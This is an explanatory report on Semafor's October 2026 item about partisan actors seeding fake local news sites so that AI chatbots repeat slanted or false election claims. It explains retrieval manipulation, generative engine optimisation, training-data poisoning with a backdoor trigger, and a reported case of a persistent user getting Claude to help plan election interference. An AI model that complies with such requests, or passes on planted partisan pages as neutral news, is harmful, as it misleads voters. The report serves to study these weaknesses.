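# Semafor's October 2026 report on partisan manipulation of AI chatbots before elections

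## What did Semafor report?

In October 2026, the American news site Semafor reported in a short item that partisan actors were manipulating AI chatbots into repeating misinformation ahead of decisive votes in Brazil, Israel and the United States. Cybersecurity firms had also found thousands of AI-made websites posing as American local news outlets. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity answer questions in ordinary language. The concern is that some people now ask a chatbot about candidates they would once have looked up in a newspaper, and that anyone who can influence the pages a chatbot draws on may be able to influence its answers.

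The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026) published an Arabic translation of the item on 24 October, titled *"Semafor": Systematic manipulation of AI to steer elections in America, Israel and Brazil*. This account relies on that translation, so phrases translated back into English may differ from Semafor's original wording. The word "systematic" appears only in the Arabic headline, and the text of the article does not support it.

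The three elections fell within about a month. Brazil held the first round of its presidential election on 4 October, before the translation came out, and set aside 25 October for a run-off. Israel elected its 26th Knesset, the country's parliament, on 27 October. In the Chinese-language *AI adds to the confusion before Israel's election*, Yeh (2026) counted 38 party lists. The vote would decide whether the bloc of the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, kept power against an opposition that Dominican Republic Post's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026) described as led by Gadi Eisenkot, a former military chief of staff. The United States held its midterms, which decide who controls Congress for the second half of a president's term, on 3 November. The Democrats won, as Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) reported in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*.

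### Where a chatbot's answer comes from

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous body of existing text, called its training data. The model can answer a question such as "What is the capital of Brazil?" using patterns it learned in training, without looking anything up. But the training data end at some date before the company releases the model, and they cover some subjects thinly. The model therefore tends to have little to draw on for a state legislature or county judgeship race, since the candidates may have won their primaries only the summer before the election and few people have written about them.

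To answer questions like these, a chatbot will often use retrieval, which means searching the web when the question is asked. It reads some of the pages it finds and writes an answer from them, usually with links. This gives anyone who can guess the question in advance a chance to influence the answer. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, gave the example of a voter who asks which candidate in a local race is better on housing affordability. Someone who has already published a page that directly answers that question can lead the chatbot to it.

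People also see such answers without opening a chatbot. Search engines such as Google now show an AI-written summary above the usual list of links. A reader who stops there sees the conclusion and perhaps the names of a few sources, but doesn't read the pages themselves.

Before a search engine or an AI company can use a page, a crawler has to fetch it. A crawler is a program that visits web pages, typically by following links, and copies their text. Site owners can block crawlers, and many media organisations block those of AI companies. Someone who builds a site to influence chatbots wants it to be crawled and will let them in. As a result, a chatbot may be able to use an imitation of a local newspaper but not a real one.

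### The claims and who made them

The translated item is only four paragraphs long, and its claims rest on quite different people's word.

| Claim | On whose word | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan actors are getting AI platforms to repeat misinformation before elections | Semafor | Brazil, Israel, United States |
| Thousands of AI-made websites pose as local news outlets | Cybersecurity firms, unnamed | United States |
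| The intended readers of these sites are the AI systems that voters consult | One firm, unnamed | United States |
| Authorities are trying to contain a flood of deepfakes | Semafor | Brazil, Israel |
| Chatbots can steer opinions and discourage turnout | Experts, by way of The Times of Israel | No country specified |
| The goal for AI should be resilience | One expert, by way of the newsletter Transformer | No country specified |

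Semafor seems to have based its report on other people's work. The translation shows no sign that Semafor's journalists ran their own tests, and it gives no example of a question put to a particular chatbot and the answer it gave.

The fake news sites are American, while Brazil and Israel appear in the item because of deepfakes, which are synthetic video, images or audio imitating a real person, so the evidence matches the countries less neatly than the opening sentence suggests. The photograph that Emarat Al Youm ran with the item shows a campaign rally where an AI-generated video of Jair Bolsonaro, the former Brazilian president, is playing. Other coverage from the last weeks of the Israeli campaign also emphasised deepfakes. Deutsche Welle's *Eleição em Israel vira laboratório político da IA* (2026) described parties using AI to make deepfakes, raise engagement on social networks and mobilise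 their voters. Kennedy (2026), in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'*, singled out Netanyahu's feed on X, where AI versions of Netanyahu and Donald Trump sit side by side laughing.

A deepfake influences the people who watch it without needing a chatbot, and it doesn't change a chatbot's answers unless the chatbot later picks up the story. In March 2026, Brazil's electoral court barred chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, even when a user asks, according to the AFP report in The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). But that rule addresses the chatbots' own advice, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever planted a web page to influence them. So the translated item doesn't show whether anyone in Brazil or Israel built websites to steer chatbots, though somebody may have.

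The phrase "partisan actors" is also stronger than the American evidence supports, at least if it refers to who did the work. The unnamed firm in Semafor's item is most likely VisionHeight, an Israeli company that investigates online threats. On 14 October it published research on a network of fake local news sites. A day later, Johnson described the sites' text in the trade publication CyberScoop as apparently written for AI crawlers and not for humans. Semafor's item contains a very similar remark, but the wording differs and the identification remains a guess. VisionHeight did not attribute the network to anyone. Huo (2026), reporting for the broadcaster NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, tried to find or reach the operators but could not. Readers can see that the pages take sides, mostly the Democrats' side, but a one-sided page is weak evidence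 of whether a party, a consultant, a wealthy supporter or a foreign government paid for it.

If the firm was VisionHeight, "thousands" is a further problem, because the firm's first published count was 37 websites. Semafor's sentence would then apply a remark about one fairly small network to a much larger group of sites, some of which may have been meant for human readers.

The warning credited to The Times of Israel is about what chatbots can do, and the item gives no example of a chatbot that kept someone home on election day. In the translation, the warning comes right after the sentence about deepfakes, so the experts seem to mean that voters are more open to influence from a chatbot than from a fake video. That could well be right, since people see videos they didn't ask for and many now expect fakes, whereas someone using a chatbot has asked a question and wants an answer. During the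 campaign, a senior figure on Israel's elections committee raised a related concern. Walla's *The elections committee warns* reported that the official spoke of political bias in chatbots and the use of personal information to influence voters, and called on technology companies to avoid voting recommendations. In that case, the fault would lie with the chatbot or the company behind it, even if no outsider had tampered with it.

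The item's last quotation is from an expert who told Transformer, a newsletter about AI, that people should stop treating AI safety as a finish line and aim for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. The quotation probably comes from *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a 21 October investigation which found that a persistent user could get Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help plan election interference. If so, the expert was discussing people who use a chatbot to plan interference, whereas the fake news sites target the chatbot itself through the pages it reads. Training a chatbot to refuse every malicious request would not improve those pages. The call for resilience may apply to both problems, but the quotation adds no evidence for Semafor's main claim.

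### False answers and one-sided answers

The most important word in the item is "misinformation", which can mean two different things. The Arabic phrase in the translation literally means "misleading information", which is broad enough to cover both.

A fact-checker can show that a statement is false by pointing to a fact it conflicts with. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, described a clear case from the American campaign in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked and probably AI-generated video appeared online. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated falsehoods from the video.

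A one-sided statement may contain no factual errors. The sites in VisionHeight's research told readers hundreds of times, with small variations, that a given candidate was the "stronger choice" for voters who cared about housing, taxes, or some other issue. That is an opinion, so a test that counted only factual errors would not mark a chatbot down for repeating it. Any harm comes from what the answer leaves out, such as the opponent's record, and from the chatbot's neutral tone. Two news researchers made this complaint in Politico Magazine in September. Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) includes a passage saying that voters were getting "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries".

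The two kinds are not fully distinct, because a page made up entirely of fair opinions can still mislead readers about who published it. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that it was understandable for campaigns and their allies to write for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crossed into deception. A chatbot that accepts the false label will present a campaign advertisement as local reporting.

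The distinction affects how to judge Semafor's claim. A fake local news site full of praise for a candidate's housing policy is good evidence for the claim only if "misinformation" covers slanted material from a disguised source as well as false statements. The remedies also differ. A company can correct a false answer once someone points it out, but a one-sided answer calls for better sources or a label identifying who is behind the current ones.

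### From a website to a vote

Semafor's opening sentence also combines several events into one. For a planted website to change an election, somebody has to build it, a chatbot has to cite it, the chatbot's answer has to be false or slanted, and a voter has to behave differently after reading that answer. Each step needs different evidence. It is easy to establish that a site exists. Showing that a chatbot cited it requires questioning the chatbot and saving its replies. Judging the answer requires checking it against independent sources. The effect on voters is the hardest to show, because it requires comparing them with similar people who never saw the answer.

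The thousands of websites in Semafor's item are part of the first of these events. If chatbots are repeating misinformation, as claimed, then the second and third have also happened, but the translation gives no example of either. The remark about turnout presents the fourth as a possibility.

In the Hebrew-language *Not only deepfakes*, published ten days before the translation, the Israeli science writer Avi Blizovsky (2026) proposed a similar ladder for AI in elections generally: technical capability, documented use, coordinated distribution and proven influence on voters. Blizovsky judged that most published cases get no further than one of the first three. In one example, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in 2024 in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the primary and "save" their vote for the general election. The call clearly used AI and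 was clearly intended to keep people from voting, but Blizovsky pointed out that sending the calls did not show how many people stayed at home because of them.

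## How can a website change what a chatbot says?

A web page can affect a chatbot's answer if the chatbot retrieves the page while answering or if the page was in the model's training data. Retrieval can work within a day of publication. Influence through training takes months, because a company has to collect the text, train a model on it and release the model. A page published in September therefore has little chance of affecting a November election through training, since most of the models voters use by then will have been trained on older text.

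Press coverage tends to confuse training with web search. The subheading of Johnson's article on the fake local news sites described their content as "designed to train AI chatbots", but the article itself describes chatbots finding the pages in a web search. A hoax from February 2026 led to the same confusion. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain put an article on a personal website that ranked technology reporters by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain first on the basis of a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google were repeating the ranking, as Germain recounted in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*. The chatbots must have found the article by searching, because no company retrains its model overnight on a day-old blog post. No training data had been poisoned, but readers discussed the hoax at Schneier on Security under the title *Poisoning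 AI Training Data* (2026).

### From the question to the answer

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which of two candidates for a state legislature, Alder or Birch (both invented), is better on housing. The chatbot's software first determines whether to search the web, and often it answers without searching. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites one in which ChatGPT answered without a web search in 57.8% of repeated trials. A page published last week has no effect on those answers.

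When a chatbot searches the web, a language model rewrites the user's question as one or more queries, such as "Alder Birch housing policy". A search system compares these with its index, the stored record of pages that crawlers have visited, and returns a list of candidates. A page that no crawler has fetched can't appear in that list. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), another program then scores the candidates for relevance and credibility, and only the few with the highest scores are kept.

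The software gives the model passages from those few pages along with the voter's question, and the model uses them to write an answer without itself being changed. If the passages are wrong, the model may detect a conflict with its training data, but that data may contain nothing about a candidate who was unknown a year ago. The answer appears with links to some of the pages. Readers can easily take these links as proof, but Martinez cites an early audit of four AI search products in which the linked pages fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences.

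Martinez breaks down the chance that an answer cites a particular page into three probabilities:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(found, if there is a search) × P(cited, if found)

In a made-up example, 100 voters ask a chatbot about Alder and Birch. The chatbot runs a web search for 60 of them, finds a planted page in half of those searches, and cites the page in half of the cases where it finds it. So 15 of the 100 voters get an answer that cites the page. This is why a page that strongly influences a model's answers when the model reads it may still reach few voters.

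Chance also affects which sources a chatbot uses. In another study that Martinez reviews, researchers put the same questions to four AI search products every day for 45 days. They scored how much the sources overlapped from one day to the next, where 1 means identical lists, and got roughly 0.34 to 0.42. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar scores. Two voters who ask the same question may therefore get answers based on quite different pages, and one screenshot of a chatbot citing a dubious site is poor evidence of how many people see that site.

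### Writing pages for chatbots

The idea that a publisher could write for this process comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers named it generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation, the older practice of getting pages to the top of Google's results. They wanted to help small publishers, who stood to lose readers once search engines began answering questions themselves.

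The researchers collected 10,000 queries and gave the top five Google results for each to GPT-3.5, then a current OpenAI model, to write an answer with citations. They rewrote one of the five pages in nine different ways and compared the resulting answers. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words cited to the rewritten page, with words near the top counting for more. Before rewriting, a page's share averaged 19.3%, close to the one-fifth expected with five pages. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%.

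This is the source of the common marketing claim that generative engine optimisation can raise visibility "by up to 40%". The figure describes how much of an answer a page gets after the experimenter has given the page to the model, not how many people see it. A page that the search never returns gets nothing. Most later research has the same limitation because, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes, it keeps the pool of retrieved pages fixed. Martinez found no technique in the 45 studies with a stable effect, over time and across platforms, on whether a chatbot finds a page.

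Rewriting a page can also make chatbots cite it less. One of the few experiments to include the search step, also in Martinez's survey, used about 171,000 documents. Optimising a page's text reduced its presence among the top 20 search results by about 9% and its final citations by 6%. *C-SEO Bench* (2025) tested rewriting methods across several subjects and found most of them largely ineffective. Moving a page higher in the list that the model receives worked much better, and the gains from rewriting shrank as more publishers adopted the same methods.

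According to Martinez, it does seem to matter consistently how closely a page matches the question and how high it ranks. In one set of experiments, models favoured text that directly addressed the question, often giving this more weight than signs of credibility that a human reader would value, such as scientific references. This helps explain the odd prose on the sites in VisionHeight's research. A sentence declaring one candidate the stronger choice on housing matches a voter's question more closely than a reporter's account of a zoning meeting does.

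Aggarwal and colleagues also found that low-ranked pages had the most to gain. When they added citations to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page increased its share by 115.1%, while the first-ranked page lost 30.3%. They thought this would help small businesses compete with large ones. It would also help an unknown partisan site compete with an established newspaper, if the site ranked in the top five.

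### What happens to newly planted pages

Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether a page that an ordinary person had just published would show up in chatbots' answers. They studied ten Chinese and Western AI search platforms, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity. They first recorded which sites the platforms cited most. Then they published 27 articles through ordinary accounts on nine such sites and asked all ten platforms related questions every day. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures, so the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even without a link.

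The articles covered a concept and a product that the researchers had made up, and a matter of opinion that many people had already written about. The percentages below count answers starting from the day a platform first cited one of the articles.

| Subject of the planted articles | Platforms that cited one within a week | Later answers that cited one | Later answers that contained a planted detail |
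|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Opinion question with existing coverage | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is the important one for an election. Planted articles did well when there was nothing else on the subject and poorly when they had competition. The subjects also differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the cause, but the pattern fits the steps above. A question about a presidential candidate's economic policy resembles the bottom row, while one about a county judgeship falls somewhere between the two.

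The table also shows that a chatbot can cite an article without repeating the details planted in it. Perplexity cited the articles on the invented concept in 37.1% of its later answers, and none of those answers contained a planted detail. In Johnson's report, Perplexity also listed one of the fake local news sites as its first source. That citation shows that Perplexity's search found the page, but it does not show whether the page influenced the answer.

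The choice of site made a large difference. In another test, the researchers placed matching articles on sites that the platforms cited often and sites they cited rarely or never. In all five pairs, the often-cited site produced a visible effect first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles, and 40 articles on a self-hosted blog brought no citation within a week. This is hard to reconcile with Germain's hot dog article, which needed only a personal website. Perhaps that site already had some standing with search engines, or perhaps Germain was lucky. Either way, a partisan site registered in the summer has more in common with the self-hosted blog. Many such sites may fail unnoticed, because reporters write about the ones that succeed.

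When planted pages did change chatbots' answers, they did so quickly, and the effect lasted after the pages were deleted. Doubao, a Chinese platform, cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT took three to five days. The researchers deleted every article on the eleventh day, and Doubao was still citing them four days later. Taking down a misleading site the weekend before an election therefore might not remove it from chatbots' answers by polling day.

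Companies already sell this service. Liu and colleagues found 13 that offer generative engine optimisation or something close to it. They paid one vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic, and within 28 minutes it had published 13 posts. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its made-up terms. A single purchase tested on one platform can't establish a success rate, but it shows that changing a chatbot's answer can cost as little as $14.

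Seeding doesn't require hacking. When it works, it does so because different companies decide whether to publish a page and whether to use it as evidence. A publishing platform checks posts against its own rules, and people who publish on their own domain avoid that check. The AI company selects pages that match the question, usually without knowing who wrote or paid for them. No person at either stage considers whether the page should inform voters. A newspaper editor would ask who runs an unfamiliar outlet before quoting it.

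### The slower route through training

For a page to affect a model through training, a crawler must first copy it. The company, or an organisation that supplies it with text, then filters the collection to remove duplicates, spam and low-quality text. Repetitive pages are an obvious target, although companies publish little about how well their filters work. The remaining text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right token slightly more likely. A single page changes these numbers by tiny amounts, and every other page on the subject changes them too. Before voters can use the model, the company trains it further to answer helpfully and refuse harmful requests.

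The model has no record of which page each thing it learned came from, so an answer based only on training has no source for the reader to check. A page's influence through training also lasts as long as the model is in service, even if the page disappears, and it extends to answers the chatbot gives without searching. This may suit an organisation planning a long campaign, such as the operators of the pro-Russian Pravda network, better than someone who wants to win one seat in November.

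The best-known experiment on how many pages it would take to change a chatbot's answers is by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and added a small number of harmful documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish. The goal was to create a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The models would produce gibberish when a prompt included the phrase and answer normally otherwise.

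The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 of these documents but failed with 100. Its success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. The largest model in the experiment learned from about 260 billion tokens, of which the 250 documents supplied about 420,000, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impossible quantity of text.

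The experiment doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot favour a candidate, mainly because no other documents connected the trigger phrase with anything, so the model had only one pattern to learn. A political claim concerns people and subjects that other pages also discuss, and the model learns from those pages too. Someone who wanted a model to call Birch corrupt would have to compete with every ordinary mention of Birch in the training data.

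To sway voters, a planted claim would also have to appear without a trigger, when people ask in their own words about housing, rents or whom to vote for. The backdoor was meant to stay hidden unless the user typed the exact phrase, which no voter would do. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is much simpler to learn than raising a claim in response to varied questions. Souly and colleagues got a second behaviour to work, a switch from English to German, but that too depended on a trigger, and they left open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

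The researchers also put their documents straight into the training data, whereas real web pages have to get past filters first. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In the experiment with German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

There is some evidence on the other side. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which about 100 poisoned examples were enough to give chosen words and phrases a negative slant in a model's output, which is much closer to political bias than gibberish is. But those examples were in the data for instruction tuning, the later training on how to respond to requests, and putting up a website isn't enough to get text into that data. The finding that the number of poisoned pages matters more than their percentage is also less comforting for obscure people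 than for famous ones. If only a dozen other pages mention Birch, 250 hostile ones might well have an effect, though that is a guess that goes beyond the published experiments.

### Data voids

The planted articles in Liu and colleagues' experiment did best on a subject with no other coverage. Researchers at Microsoft named such subjects "data voids" because the available information is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". Search engines had this weakness long before chatbots, but a reader may notice that the links on a results page are few and unfamiliar. A chatbot turns the same pages into fluent paragraphs that look much like its answer on any other subject.

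Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, gave two examples from the war in Ukraine. When researchers asked ten leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which newspapers worldwide had covered in detail, nine correctly identified it as a Russian atrocity. The tenth, the Chinese model DeepSeek, gave the Chinese government's position. Several chatbots, however, repeated a false story that a Danish pilot named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike while training Ukrainian forces. No such pilot existed, so a search could find no earlier reporting about him. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI developers data on false claims, and so has an interest in the problem appearing serious. Researchers disagree about how much such errors result from deliberate seeding and how much from a shortage of better pages. There is less dispute that chatbots do better on well-covered subjects than on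 obscure ones, and Liu and colleagues' results also suggest this.

A presidential race is far from a data void. Thousands of journalists write about the candidates for a year or more, opponents and fact-checkers examine their claims, and the candidates have long records, so a new site adds little to what is already available. For a seat in a state legislature, the only other sources may be an election notice, a report on the primary and the candidates' own websites. Smaller languages have a similar problem. Sadeghi reports that in tests, chatbots were especially prone to citing pro-Russian pages in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, which have less reliable text to cite.

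Even when local news covers a race well, it may not answer a particular question about it. A reporter may describe both candidates' housing plans in three articles without saying which is better, because reporters generally leave that to the reader. But voters ask chatbots which plan is better, and a partisan site that explicitly states a preference can then be the only close match to the question.

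### Eight pages

In an invented example, a voter asks a chatbot which candidate is better on housing, and its search returns eight pages. If the voter is asking about a little-covered race between Alder and Birch, five of the pages come from one network of partisan sites posing as separate local newspapers, and all five recommend Alder. The other three are a real newspaper's report on the primary, the election office's list of candidates and a civic group's questionnaire, which both candidates filled in. If the voter is asking about a well-covered race for governor, one page comes from the network and seven come from independent news outlets.

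Suppose first that the chatbot gives every page equal weight. In the local race, the network has 62.5% of the total weight, and the voter may read that "most local outlets consider Alder the stronger choice on housing". That sentence accurately describes the pages, but it misleads the voter because the outlets favoring Alder all belong to one publisher. In the race for governor, the network has only 12.5%, so the answer would probably set out the candidates' plans as the independent outlets report them and include the network's view, if at all, as one opinion.

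Suppose the chatbot weighs pages by reputation, with a weight of 1 for each established source and a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, for each network page. The network's share is then 5*w* / (5*w* + 3) in the local race and *w* / (*w* + 7) in the race for governor. If *w* is 0.2, those shares are 25% and just under 3%. The network has a majority in the local race only if *w* is above 0.6.

| How the chatbot weighs the pages | Network's share, local race | Network's share, race for governor |
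|---|---|---|
| All pages equally | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Network pages at one fifth | 25% | 2.8% |
| All network pages together as one source | 25% | 12.5% |

With reputation weighting, a good answer about the local race would give the two candidates' replies to the questionnaire and add that few independent sources compare them. That is less satisfying than a recommendation, but it is accurate. The weighting doesn't supply missing information. If the civic group had never sent out its questionnaire, the chatbot would have nothing reliable to offer on housing and should tell the voter so.

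The approach in the bottom row of the table works as well in the local race and requires no judgement about reputation. It only requires recognising that the five sites belong together, which is difficult when their owners hide this. The sites in VisionHeight's research cite one another, and Carl Miller's *AI Manipulation* describes an influence operation that used a web of 437 links to make one source look like many.

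A real model doesn't compute shares like these, and it may behave worse than the arithmetic suggests. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The newspapers got this extra weight from their names alone, which combined common American newspaper titles with a fictional town. Most models also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the subject, so a fake local news site gets both advantages for the cost of a domain name.

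Repetition then overturned the ranking. When the researchers showed the models the same claim twice, from two social media users, against one contrary statement from a government agency, every model came to favor the social media version. The average shift in probability was about 34 percentage points. Showing the claim twice from a single user had nearly the same effect, at 30 points. But when the researchers attributed one copy of the claim to both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favored the government's version. The repeated text influenced the models more than the number of people behind it. Five sites that publish the same praise with small changes in wording come close to the conditions in which these models did worst.

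Telling the models to consider each source's credibility and ignore mere repetition helped somewhat, but usually failed to restore their original preferences. *ConflictScore* (2026) reports a similarly modest result from a preliminary test, in which having a model judge the trustworthiness of documents before revising its answers raised its score on a truthfulness test from 85.03 to 85.19. Schuster and colleagues had more success with extra training, which cut one small model's bias towards repeated text by up to 79.2%. Their tests used multiple-choice questions and freely downloadable models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. A commercial chatbot that searches several times and reasons at length may well do better, and its search system may remove near-identical pages before the model reads them.

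Schuster and colleagues also let the models reply that the question couldn't be answered. Most models seldom did, although nothing in the material showed which fact was right. Answering anyway is harmless when good sources exist, but in a data void it gives whoever wrote the few available pages a better chance of supplying the answer.

### Who lets the crawlers in

The real newspaper's report may be missing from the eight pages, though the example assumed it was there. A website can publish a file named robots.txt, which lists the crawlers its owner wants to keep out. Crawlers can ignore the file, but those run by the large AI companies generally follow it. Many publishers use it to stop AI companies from taking their articles without payment.

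Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that grades news sources. Among the sites that had such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites doing so had risen from 23% in September 2023.

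The blocks affect both routes. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to gather training data and another, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages when somebody asks a question. In May 2025, about 53% of the reputable sites blocked GPTBot and 45% blocked ChatGPT-User. A publisher can block one crawler and allow the other, so a newspaper that keeps its archive out of training may still appear in answers with a link.

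Suppose the newspaper blocks the crawler, so its report on the race between Alder and Birch drops out. The network then has five of the seven remaining pages, or 71%. If a sixth network page takes the newspaper's place, the network has six of eight, or 75%. In the race for governor, losing one newspaper hardly matters, because another outlet with much the same story can replace it. Crawler blocking therefore does the most damage where coverage was already thinnest. Johnson reported that the sites in VisionHeight's research specifically allowed the crawlers of the major American AI companies.

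Nobody has yet measured how much this changes the answers that voters get. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues examined what site owners asked for, but they did not check what the crawlers did and could not see the companies' training data. The difference between the two groups is also smaller by another measure. Some sites refuse to send their pages to a crawler that identifies itself, rather than relying on robots.txt, and about a quarter of each group did this to Anthropic's ClaudeBot. Some large publishers block crawlers in general but license their articles to particular AI companies, so their reporting can still reach the chatbots. A small-town newspaper is less likely to have such a contract.

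## What was on the fake American local news sites?

VisionHeight published its research under the headline "Someone Is Manipulating Your AI to Swing Your Vote". The one-line summary on the firm's *Resource center* page describes 37 anonymous "local news" sites that somebody set up in a single evening. They had names like Wolverine State Report, Peach State Bulletin and Tarheel State Report, after the nicknames of Michigan, Georgia and North Carolina. These names cover whole states, although Johnson calls the network hyperlocal. The operator can therefore use one site for pages about a congressional race in one part of the state and a judge in another.

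Each state had five or six sites. Some presented themselves as hard news and others as opinion or editorial, and they cited one another, which could make each site appear to have the backing of up to five others. One guess is that the split between news and opinion also helped disguise the sites, because readers expect an opinion site to endorse candidates, and a "news" site can then report the endorsement as an event.

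### "The stronger choice"

Much of the writing on the pages consisted of the "stronger choice" sentence. It didn't read like journalism, and Johnson thought no human would find it coherent or compelling.

Text like this is easy to produce. Using the invented candidate Alder again, somebody could write that Alder is the stronger choice for voters who care about housing, then repeat the sentence for taxes and schools. Ten issues and 30 candidates give 300 sentences, which a spreadsheet can fill in within minutes. Anyone who reads the pages from top to bottom will notice the repetition at once, but a voter who asks a chatbot about taxes probably won't, because the chatbot needs only the sentence about taxes.

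The formula also leaves out the reasons for supporting the candidate. A newspaper endorsement normally explains what the candidate has done or promised and why the opponent's plan is worse. A sentence that stays the same for every issue can't include that comparison, which suggests that nobody made one.

Nitsan Daniel, VisionHeight's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Johnson that the operators had built the content to "optimize the probability for AI crawlers and the model to be influenced". The direct answers to voters' likely questions and the crawler settings are better evidence of this than the repetitive text. Repetition alone would be weak evidence, since people wrote repetitive pages to climb Google's search rankings long before chatbots existed.

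Those settings need careful interpretation, because Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that most dubious sites are open to AI crawlers anyway. Crawlers treat a site as open unless its robots.txt file tells them otherwise, so these sites didn't need to give the major American AI companies explicit permission. The fact that they did suggests that whoever configured them had AI companies in mind. The operator may instead have copied a ready-made template that already included the permissions, in which case the template's author had AI companies in mind and the operator at least chose to use it.

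### The states and the races

VisionHeight's post covered six states. By the time Johnson's article appeared a day later, Daniel had counted at least 14 states and 460 pages of content. The states were Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, Nevada, North Carolina, Pennsylvania, Texas, Virginia and Wisconsin.

The figure of 460 is for pages and the figure of 37 is for sites, so the difference between them does not show that the network grew. If all 14 states had five or six sites, there would be 70 to 84 sites with about six pages each, which is fewer than a real local newspaper publishes in a week. Hundreds of repetitions over 460 pages would also mean that the "stronger choice" formula made up a good part of the network's content.

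In at least seven of the states, the sites took sides in one or more races for the House of Representatives. Others covered secretaries of state, who run elections in many states, as well as statewide judicial posts and local offices. Johnson's examples include no race for governor or the Senate, although several of these states had prominent ones. Somebody who understood data voids would probably choose roughly these targets.

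House races fit that explanation less well. Close ones attract national reporters, a lot of advertising and attention from the opposing party, although safe districts may get very little coverage. The operators may also simply have picked the races they cared about, without considering how chatbots would handle them.

### What the chatbots did with the sites

Most of VisionHeight's research concerned the AI answers that Google shows in its search results, but the citation Johnson describes came from Perplexity, which listed Tarheel State Report first. This confirms that a page from the network could rank above every other page the search returned. Calculating a success rate would require knowing how many questions the researchers asked and how many of the answers cited no site in the network.

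Huo's investigation for NPR, published on 30 October, had a different result for Google. It found that ChatGPT picked up the sites but Google's products did not. Huo and VisionHeight were very probably looking at the same network, since both described anonymous sites that posed as local news and promoted midterm candidates, and they were writing within the same few weeks. Their lists of sites may have differed, though, because VisionHeight was still finding new ones in mid-October.

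The disagreement over Google may be smaller than it looks. A researcher can spend most of a study on Google's answers without finding that they cite the sites, and the only product Johnson names as a confirmed case is Perplexity. On the other hand, VisionHeight's summary claims that the network "is feeding ready-made midterm answers" to chatbots, which is a claim of success and not only of intent. If the firm did see Google's answers use the sites, there are several ways in which Huo could later have found nothing:

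- Google had two weeks after VisionHeight's post in which to remove the sites or rank them lower. Whether it did so is a separate question.
- Google has more than one AI product. The summary above the search results and the Gemini chatbot can give different answers to the same question.
- The two sets of questions may have differed. A page that closely matches a question about housing in one district may never appear for a general question about the candidates.
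- Sources change from day to day even when the question stays the same, as the repeated tests in Martinez's survey showed.

Timing seems the most natural explanation, but only saved answers from both dates could confirm it. Whether Google's answers used the sites matters because Google shows its summaries to people doing ordinary searches, a much larger audience than Perplexity's. If Google's answers never used the sites, the network missed the largest group of voters it could have reached. ChatGPT could still have given it a large audience, but only among people who asked about these races and whose questions led to a web search.

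VisionHeight also has a commercial interest in an alarming headline, because it sells intelligence about malicious websites and servers. There is little reason to doubt that the sites existed, since anyone could visit them and Huo looked into them too. The words "swing your vote" deserve more caution, because neither the sites' text nor the Perplexity citation shows that a voter changed their mind.

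### Who was behind the network

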